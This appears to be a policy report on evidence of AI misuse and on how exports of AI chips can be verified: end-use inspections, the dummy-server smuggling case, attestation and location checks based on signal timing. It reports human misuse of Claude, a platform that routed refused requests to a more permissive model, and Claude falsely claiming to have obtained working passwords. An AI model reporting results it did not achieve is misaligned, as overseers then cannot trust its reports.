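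In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had learned of from its own systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes hackers who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. They targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80–90% of the work, according to *Anthropic* (SecureWorld, 2025). *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that they breached a small number of the targets.

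These logs record both how the model was used and what effect it had, because the provider can follow an intrusion command by command. But outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, but security researchers complained that it had not published the internet addresses and file signatures that investigators normally share. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the 80–90% automation figure measures the share of work automated and is a poor guide to how much the hackers gained.

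Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists technical indicators for several of them. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and returned within hours to ask what had gone wrong. Investigators can learn of a failure from such logs sooner than they usually could from wreckage. Anthropic could see only part of the programme, though, and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

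Two of the 2026 cases involved models that Anthropic could not monitor. A consultant who was probably working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran entirely on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped the engineering work but not the surveillance. In China, a defence researcher built software for choosing which air-defence targets to attack, set its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, and connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic's evidence linked the account to the Academy of Military Sciences, the body behind ChatBIT. In both cases, the local model was discovered only because its user also used a hosted model.

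A hosting provider's records can also point to the wrong person. For a month, a hacker who attacked European political parties used only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests seemed to come from those customers. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Another platform sent virologists' requests through a service that keeps no prompts. An account name is therefore weaker evidence of the recipient's identity than it seems, unless the provider can tie it to a real person by other means.

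### Marginal risk

Proof that somebody misused a model doesn't show how much harm its release added. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and older software. For example, a model that explains how to write a fraudulent email adds little risk if people can easily find templates with a search engine. By this measure, they thought open models added considerable risk of fake intimate imagery but, at the time, little risk of automated hacking.

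Anthropic's biological cases contain evidence for and against the marginal-risk argument. The platform for virologists served researchers who were planning to alter the chikungunya virus. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's more permissive model. This supports the argument, since one supplier's refusal did not deny the researchers help. In another case, Anthropic's filters restricted a researcher working on bird flu to its weakest models. The company, assessing its own safeguards, estimates that those models gave mostly clerical help. If so, the restriction made a difference, at least until the researcher found a stronger model elsewhere.

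The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that a developer cannot withdraw published weights. The provider of a hosted model can change its filters or close accounts when it discovers a new kind of misuse, as Anthropic did. Stable Diffusion's developers filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, but many users kept the earlier versions. Runway, which had helped develop version 1.5, deleted its copy from Hugging Face in 2024, but other users' copies remained available.

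Repeated releases also raise the baseline against which each new model is judged. If each new open model helps an attacker 10% more than the best one already available, each might look acceptable on its own, but after ten releases the attacker has about 2.6 times as much help as at the start (1.1¹⁰). Defenders of open release can answer that the public's defences improve over the same period, partly thanks to the same models. That is plausible for software, which companies can patch in days, but less so for child-abuse images or an engineered virus.

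### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the amount by which a model improves what a person can do. Researchers can measure it most directly with a randomised trial, which avoids the selection problem in studies of arms buyers because chance decides who gets the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

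One group of 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 people could also use the internet, but the researchers blocked their access to language models. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

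This result is much less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. An 80% chance would have required well over 300 people in each group.

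Other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with the models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More people with the models also reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a lower chance of success and a much higher one, and they chose the analysis after seeing the results.

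The models' weaknesses were partly specific to 2025. They often gave wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two-fifths of participants with the models never uploaded a picture for analysis, although judging cell health is largely visual. Later models make fewer mistakes with sequences, and users may learn to get more from them. Anthropic says tests showed its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

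The trial also doesn't measure how much one supplier's new open model adds to those already available. Its control group had no language model, so the comparison measures the effect of having several good ones. To isolate the new model's effect, researchers would have to give both groups every existing model and only one group the new one. The difference would probably be smaller than in Hong's trial and would take even more participants to detect.

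### Misuse that nobody sees

The published cases are a poor guide to how often misuse happens. Providers report only the misuse that they detect and choose to publish, and Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 excludes anyone who evaded both its automated safeguards and its investigators.

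Misuse of downloaded models mostly comes to light by accident. The ChatBIT team chose to publish, LAMEHUG's developers left the model's name in their code, and the consultant in Mali also used Claude. Researchers who keep their work secret and criminals who use only local models would not appear in any of these sources.

Nobody knows the real detection rates, but an invented example shows how far this could distort a comparison. Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 serious cases of misuse on hosted models and 500 on downloaded models. If providers detect half of the hosted cases and one in fifty of the downloaded cases comes to light, the public would know of 500 hosted cases and ten involving downloads. Hosted models would seem to be misused fifty times as often, although the true ratio was two to one.

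Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of global AI workloads at 1% in late 2024 and 30% at the end of 2025. Even if users misused Chinese and American models at the same rate, this growth would put Chinese models in far more incidents in 2026 than in 2024. Commercial interests may also affect which cases companies publicise. Anthropic sells hosted models, so it benefits if customers and governments value a provider's ability to watch for misuse.

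Investigators could get a fairer estimate from cases they discovered for reasons unrelated to AI. Police could record which models, if any, they find on every computer they seize in fraud and child-abuse investigations. Companies that clean up after hacking attacks could do the same for the malware they recover. The estimated share of cases that involve a downloaded model would then depend much less on whether the user happened to name it.

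## What inspectors can establish after delivery

When a government licenses a weapon or sensitive machine for export, it can later send an officer, often one posted at an embassy, to check whether the buyer still has it. The officer arranges the visit with the buyer and sometimes with the buyer's government. During the visit, the officer compares serial numbers with the export papers and asks what the equipment is for, then rates the check favourable or unfavourable. At best, this establishes who held the item on the day of the visit.

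### What the monitoring programmes have found

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks some of the arms that American companies sell abroad. In fiscal year 2025 it began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* gives an unfavourable rate of 30% for fiscal 2022, or 67 of 226 cases.

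Few of these ratings mean that anyone found a weapon in the wrong hands. The most common cause in 2025 was refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about the foreign party, and in 20 they could not confirm that it had ordered or received the goods. Officials use a watch list to choose which transactions to check, and these already look suspicious, so the 27% rate does not indicate what share of all arms exports is diverted. The regional rates are even less informative. Sub-Saharan Africa's rate fell from 40% to 10% in a year, but the region accounted for only about 27 of the new checks, so a few cases can change the rate substantially.

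The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the US government itself transfers. For the most sensitive items, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles, officials must inspect the recipient's stores and count every item by serial number. Russia's invasion in February 2022 made that impossible in Ukraine, and American staff resumed limited counts there only that October. The Pentagon inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that in June 2023 inventories were overdue for 60% of the designated items, worth about $1 billion. By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12%, worth about $200 million.

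Items overdue for inventory may not be missing. Much of the improvement came from letting Ukrainian forces count their own weapons and report the results. That was sensible in a war, but a recipient's own count is weaker evidence than one by a visiting inspector. The inspector general also found no inventory data for 30% of the weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with American consent. The Pentagon and the State Department had never agreed who would notify the American offices at each end of these transfers. A chip can drop out of the records in the same way when a distributor sells it to a reseller.

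Officials can also collect reports of possible violations without ever ruling on them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 such incidents in February 2025 (*U.S. Arms Transfers*, 2025). The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO found that, for most of the known incidents, the department could not show that it had decided whether the law required a report.

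BIS, which is responsible for checking chips, made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. At a congressional hearing in 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 such officers, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. If so, each officer averaged about 147 checks a year, or roughly three every working week, covering everything BIS controls, not just chips. That would leave little time for more than a visit and some questions.

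Germany checks far fewer exports but secures the buyer's agreement first. Since 2015 it has required some foreign government buyers of small arms to accept visits by German officials as a condition of sale. Officials made the first visit, to India, in 2017 and have made only a few a year since. A buyer that refuses a visit breaks its written agreement, and Germany can then withhold further licences.

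### Supercomputers in the 1990s

The closest precedent for monitoring AI chips is an American attempt to visit every powerful computer sold to certain countries. The Clinton administration relaxed its licensing rules in 1996, and within two years American computers were found at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military research institute. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to about fifty countries, including China, India and Russia. Theoretical operations per second served the purpose that total processing performance serves for chips today. The act also required the Commerce Department to visit each machine after delivery.

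In the first year, the US Commerce Department checked about a quarter of some 390 exported computers. Most of the rest were in China, which had agreed to visits only in mid-1998 and kept control over which ones took place. Even a completed check established only where a computer was. Inspectors could not see from the machine itself whether it was forecasting the weather or simulating a warhead. GAO pointed out at the time that they would have to examine its software and data to find out what it was calculating, which would take specialists and an intrusive search.

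The threshold also went out of date. Desktop computers were exceeding the original limit of 2,000 by about 2000, and the government had raised it to 190,000 by 2002. A law that required a visit to every AI chip above a fixed performance would also need frequent revision.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined checks on all kinds of dual-use exports and concluded that they gave "limited assurance" of proper use. In the period it covers, fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department checked 428 of the 7,680 licences it had approved for countries of concern, about 6%. Its officials rated 82% of those checks favourable, but in 62 of the favourable cases, about one in six, no agent had seen the item.

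This had ordinary causes. Agents made 104 of the checks at the importer's office, not the user's. A Russian company had bought thermal cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one were in the field when agents visited, so the agents took the company's word for the rest. Other items had been built into larger products or used up.

The agents were also poorly prepared to judge how exported goods were used. Nearly every licence carried conditions, such as a ban on military use, but 9 of the 25 companies GAO interviewed said nobody had asked them about the conditions, and only 5 had a copy of them. Over three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other technologies that together accounted for 89% of the checks. Preparation helped in February 2003, when a team of engineers spent a day studying a type of chip-making equipment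 before examining the exported machines in China, and was able to conclude that the company was complying.

Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of the checks, which were one of many sources of information. But its own guidance had called them the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export. Its officials also said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check. In a separate report that month on cruise missile and drone technology, GAO found that too few checks had taken place to determine how far buyers were complying.

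### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip in a data centre to be fairly sure of finding a problem, provided that they choose at random. Suppose that a share f of the chips is gone, with fakes in their place, and that an inspector who examines a fake recognises it with probability q. One random check then exposes the fraud with probability fq and fails to with probability 1 − fq. If the checks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − fq)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fake is therefore:

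1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

| Share missing (f) | Chance of spotting a fake (q) | Chance of finding one in 30 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 96% | 29 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 1 | 26% | 299 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 6% | 1,497 |

The number of checks an inspector needs hardly depends on the size of the data centre. Thirty checks work about as well in a hall of 100,000 chips as in one of 1,000, as long as the same share is missing. Poor recognition of fakes greatly increases the number, and an inspector who spots one fake in five needs about five times as many checks as one who spots them all.

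The formula also overstates a poor inspector's chance of finding a fake, because it assumes that each fake gives an independent chance of detection. If the fakes are all of one kind, an inspector who is fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the rest. Suppose that one inspector in five would recognise every fake and the other four none. The chance of finding a fake in 30 checks is then a fifth of 96%, or 19%, and more checks cannot raise it above 20%.

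The inspector has to choose which chips to check. If the buyer chooses which racks to show, no chips will be missing from them, however many are missing elsewhere. A sound procedure is to draw serial numbers at random from the supplier's sales records and ask the buyer to produce those machines. If 37% of Megaspeed's imports really left, checking seven randomly chosen processors this way would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so reading all eighty chips in ten servers is closer to ten independent checks than eighty.

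This procedure needs an accurate list. BIS can use its licence and export records, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that these records total past shipments and don't show what a site holds today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres that hold a special pre-approval.

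### The dummy servers

The most detailed public account of how a buyer might defeat an inspection comes from prosecutors in the Super Micro case, which has not yet gone to trial. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer, claimed to store its servers. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China.

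Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious enough to hold shipments and order audits. NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the allegation that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, helped Company-1 control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space.

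Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, prosecutors say, Ting-Wei Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the replicas and boxes, and repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Sun pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to obstruct justice, which strongly supports the general account of the staging but doesn't confirm every detail.

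According to this account, an officer with a list of serial numbers could have found every number on the list, because labels can be moved between machines. To spot a fake, the officer would have had to notice a badly attached sticker or a wrong weight. Choosing servers at random would not have helped, since almost every server in the room was a fake.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance, examine stickers for tampering, and test whether the equipment works. They would use serial numbers as a first screen and confirm the result by attestation, which relies on the unique cryptographic key in each advanced AI chip. The inspector has the server switched on and sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key. The inspector then uses the manufacturer's records to identify the chip that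 produced the signature. Neither an empty case nor a replica with a real server's sticker can produce the right signature.

A buyer could defeat attestation on an internet-connected server by passing the inspector's number to the real chip in Shenzhen and returning its signature. The inspector should therefore connect directly to the machine and cut its other connections. Timing the reply can also expose a distant chip. Powering servers in a warehouse is difficult, but the inspector needs to start only the few drawn at random. Buyers who say their servers are still in crates should expect to unpack some.

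A buyer could also borrow genuine servers from another site for the day. Attestation would expose this if the inspector compared the chips' identities with the list for that site, or inspected both sites on the same day. None of these measures would show what the servers do after the inspector leaves.

### Sites that nobody declared

An inspection, however thorough, covers only the places on the inspectors' list. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and reported no diversion of nuclear material. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at a research centre the inspectors visited. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this failure to detect the work partly to the agency's routine of inspecting one facility at a time.

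In 1997 the IAEA's members approved the Additional Protocol. States that accept it give the agency more information and access to more places at short notice. The agency also began to assess each state as a whole, using satellite images, trade data and environmental samples along with its inspections. Inspectors could then check whether a country's activities made sense together and visit the places where they did not.

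The same approach suits chips, and in one respect it should be easier. Iraq could build secret equipment itself, but every genuine Nvidia chip that is smuggled was first sold by Nvidia, so a complete sales record would account for all of them. Following each chip through later sales is harder, though other information, such as a buyer's power supply, can partly make up for missing resale records. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that US officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai company in the Super Micro case lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space its orders required. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a project of that size would have been well known. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag. That is reasonable for an order placed before a building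 is finished, but less convincing with each further delivery.

### Video checks and short-notice returns

Avellar and Grunewald look for checks, such as video inspection, that don't depend on BIS hiring many more officers. Inspectors can install fixed cameras. The IAEA uses them in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors used them at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Alternatively, a data centre employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor chooses the route and asks to see particular racks.

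Staff could feed the auditor synthetic video instead. To make this harder, the auditor would control the encrypted connection and make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a certain server. Each fixed camera would carry a cryptographic identity and be in view of another camera, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other. Even live, authentic video could show a dummy server, because the auditor cannot lift or probe the machine during a video walkthrough. Video works best when staff also start the machine and return its attestation.

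Unlike walkthroughs and visits, fixed cameras record what happens between inspections. The Justice Department says surveillance cameras filmed the two men preparing the dummies. If inspectors had been watching the footage live, the hair dryer would have revealed the scheme before the visit.

Under the other proposal, BIS would keep a registry of chips and their owners, pick serial numbers at random, and require each owner to send the chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check its identity and send it back. A chip in China would be hard to deliver in time, and staff handling the chip should nearly always recognise a fake. By the formula above, if a tenth of the chips were missing, 30 requests would have about a 96% chance of selecting at least one of them. No government has yet used such requests to enforce export controls.

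A smuggler who is ready for the request might meet the 48-hour deadline, because a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon with a chip in his luggage. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established shipping company, whose records would show where the parcel was sent from, but the courier could post the chip after landing. A shorter deadline and several requests at once would raise the risk of getting caught. The method works best against large diversions, because the organisers would have to find particular chips among thousands already scattered across Chinese buyers.

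Some owners would say that the requested chip had failed and that they had thrown it away. Inspectors can check this excuse against normal failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, if seven owners each received 30 requests in the first year after delivery, about one of the 210 requested chips would have failed. Three failures among one owner's 30 chips would call for an inspection. Other data centres may run their chips harder, so a fair rule would use a higher rate. BIS could also require owners to keep failed chips or to report them when they fail.

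Judging by the same replacement figures, sending a few chips away would probably cost a large owner little, though the server would be out of use while technicians removed a chip. The government would bear a heavier burden because BIS has no such registry and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. The proposal would therefore begin in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

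Private auditors could do some of this work if BIS set up a system to accredit them, which it has not done. The allegation about the "friendly" auditor is a reason for BIS, rather than the company under inspection, to choose the auditor. An auditor who depends on the buyer or seller for future contracts has little reason to ask for a server to be switched on.

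## Checking where a chip is by timing its signals

Attestation can also work without an inspector on site. If a server times a chip's signed reply, the delay gives a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Researchers call this delay-based location verification. It could be used to check every connected chip every day.

### From a delay to a distance

The check has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
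2. The chip signs the number and returns the signature, which identifies the chip just as it does in an inspection.
3. The landmark converts the time the exchange took into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, the owner can't record one reply and send it again later. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and this one has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of the exchange allows for at most 100 km of distance. If t is the measured time, s the least time the chip needs to compute a signature, and v the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies:

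d ≤ v × (t − s) / 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal sent over fibre from a landmark in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back takes at least about 26 ms, not counting the time the chip needs to sign its reply. If the landmark receives a reply within 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km, so it is not in Shenzhen. The data centre near Kuala Lumpur in the invented shipment is about 300 km from Singapore, so its chips could reply within 5 ms.

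Radio, laser and satellite links can carry signals faster than fibre, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. No signal can travel faster than that, so a landmark that assumes this speed when converting signal time to distance gets a looser but safer limit on how far away the chip can be.

| Reply time in Singapore | Maximum distance, fibre | Maximum distance, vacuum | Is Shenzhen excluded? |
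|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal travelled by fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank that published Avellar and Grunewald's study, illustrates the method with real internet delays. Signals take 4.665 ms to travel one way between Tokyo and Osaka, so a landmark in Osaka can place a Tokyo chip within 933 km, a circle that includes no part of China. Signals from Shanghai take 24.24 ms, which gives a circle of 4,848 km. That circle also covers all of Japan, so officials could not use it to tell whether the chip was in China.

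### Slow replies and silent chips

An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may mean only that the connection is poor. For example, IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, nearly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, about nine times as far. An unsigned implementation note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends that each landmark send several signals, typically 20, and use the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time.

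IAPS suggests a fixed time limit for the chip's reply. If the chip takes longer, officials would treat its location as unverified and investigate, without concluding that the chip has moved. The owner would then have to provide a good enough connection.

Landmarks close to the data centre make such a limit easier to meet. A chip near Kuala Lumpur should answer a landmark in the same city within a few milliseconds. Officials could allow it 10 ms, because a reply within that time must come from within 1,500 km, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, and every Chinese city is farther away. Timing works less well near a border. IAPS uses the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner claims it is in Gdańsk, Poland, about 100 km away. One extra millisecond of delay is enough to make both places possible.

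A chip that is switched off, packed in a crate or disconnected from the internet sends no reply. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, the method therefore cannot detect diversion while chips are being shipped or stored. This is a serious gap because the alleged Super Micro diversion happened during shipping.

A missing reply can still be useful if the authorities expect one. If the licence for the invented shipment had required every chip to answer a landmark within 60 days of delivery, the 940 chips that went to Shenzhen would have missed the deadline, and BIS would have had a reason to visit seven months before its inspector did. Someone would still have had to check in person, because the missing replies alone would not have shown whether the chips were in Shenzhen or in a Malaysian warehouse. The smuggled chips could also have kept working on a closed network in China. To prevent that,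 the manufacturer would have to build chips that shut down unless a server regularly approves them, which is what opponents of the technology fear most.

### Stolen keys, false landmarks and faster links

A smuggler could not pass a timing check from a landmark in Singapore by forwarding the random number from Malaysia to the real chip in Shenzhen, because the round trip would still take at least 26 ms over fibre. But if the smuggler copied the chip's key onto an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer could sign the number itself and pass every test.

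Nvidia's key is inside the chip, which makes it hard to extract. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's security system, which uses this key, was not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone who holds the chip. They suggest that attackers could recover keys with laboratory tools such as focused ion beams, which cut into a chip at microscopic scale. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip, a considerable obstacle for anyone moving thousands. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would be much more damaging.

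Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small manufacturing differences instead of keys. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its pattern for many random starting values. On 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. When the researchers ran it twice and used the better match, it was right every time.

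The program takes about 2.9 seconds per run, so a 1% variation in run time, or 29 ms, could hide the entire round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. An attacker who made the program run 1% faster would gain the same margin. Tee and Happel identify both risks and say that researchers still have to test whether the patterns survive transport and changes in temperature.

An attacker could also take over a landmark and have it report false times. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. Officials can reduce this risk by requiring several landmarks to agree. They also don't need landmarks inside China, where the state could most easily seize them, because they are trying to confirm that chips are in permitted countries.

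A chip's owner could also lease dark fibre, which is unused cable that it can reserve for its own signals. IAPS estimates that a private strand from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre avoids congestion and detours, so it can fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays. It cannot beat a limit based on the full speed of light in fibre, so a chip in Shenzhen would still need 26 ms to reply to a signal from Singapore. Beating that limit would take satellites or lasers, which a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum also allows for. IAPS warns that the vacuum limit might fail to clear correctly located chips in more than half of cases, based on its experiments with real landmark delays. More landmarks near data centres should reduce that share.

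### Tests and costs

Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of this check on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that they used Google's cloud servers as reference points, which suggests that a government would not have to build its own network.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) report more detailed results in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, from tests on GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) rented from cloud providers. They could time signals to only 30 reference machines from a GPU said to be in Sofia, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. That ruled out nine of eleven false locations, including New York, but not Reykjavik. They then timed signals to an Nvidia B200 from 169 devices in a public measurement network, which placed it within 44 km of its stated location and ruled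 out all eleven false ones. The same method placed an older V100, which had fewer devices nearby, within 270 km.

One of the 169 devices recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered position. That position must have been wrong, so the researchers discarded the device. A landmark with a wrong address can mislead investigators as badly as one that an attacker controls. Nobody in these tests was trying to cheat, and for the B200 the devices timed replies from the host computer, not signatures from the chip. The results therefore show how precisely landmarks can locate a cooperative data centre, but they do not show how well the method would work against a smuggler.

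Cost estimates have risen as researchers have planned for more landmarks. In 2024 IAPS expected the system to need several dozen at most and to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald now cite $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, plus under $1 million to develop the chips' firmware (their built-in software). The landmark range corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in a few weeks. BIS would also have to pay investigators to follow up alarms.

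### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now sells a service, Fleet Intelligence, that checks chips' locations and monitors their health and configuration. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, customers install software on their servers that estimates which country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says the service supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For Hopper chips, the service therefore lacks the cryptographic proof of identity that a secure location check depends on.

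The software cannot switch a chip off. While it was optional, it was also unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to install it, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Nvidia has since required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

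Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Megaspeed alone imported more processors than that. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It has also not given a start date or explained how audits will check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. The company's new rule could help honest neoclouds document their stock, but it is too early to know whether it would expose a dishonest one.

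### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

A July 2025 U.S. House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and let exporters comply through periodic site audits or certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, as well as through landmarks. Licence holders would have to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The draft also states that nothing in it directs the department to require features that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a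 kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing limits a chip's functions outside approved places.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 4 December Eastland reported that it had received the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence act, with minimal changes. She said it would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The final text was not yet public at the time, so it is uncertain how much of the July 2025 wording survives.

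### Backdoors, false alarms and lost sales

Nvidia has resisted proposals to make trackers compulsory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company's earlier reply: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Nvidia warns that a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or a kill switch that disables chips remotely would give hackers a target and destroy customers' trust.

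Chinese officials had already raised the same suspicion in July 2025, when the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to sell lawfully in China. Transformer reports that the American tracking bill appears to have fuelled these concerns. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors.

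Critics also compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, an American proposal from the 1990s that would have given the government a way to read encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, rejects the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), saying that a delay-based check would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". His argument holds for the customer's data, because the landmark only receives a signature and measures the delay.

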